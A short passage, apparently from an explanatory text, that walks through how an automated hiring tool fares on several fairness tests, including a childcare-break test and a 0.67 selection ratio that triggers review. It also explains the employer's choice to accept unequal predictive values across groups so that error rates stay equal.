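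Suppose the work sample agrees with the employer's original file. The tool then passes the non-bias test, since its interval of ± 7.4 points is inside the limit. It passes the test with names because it never receives them. It probably fails the test with childcare breaks, because taking one lowers the chance of an interview for applicants like Anna. Its ratio of 0.67 also triggers a review, which might find the retrained version that identifies as many suitable people with a smaller gap. That version would have to go through every test again, because moving places between the groups also changes their false negative rates.

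A recruiter could object to the row on predictive values. The tool's recommendations are less reliable for group B, and the specification allows this because equalising predictive values would make the error rates unequal. The employer has decided that missing a suitable person is worse than wasting an interview. The employer would have reason to decide differently if interviews were very expensive, or if recruiters began to ignore recommendations for group B.
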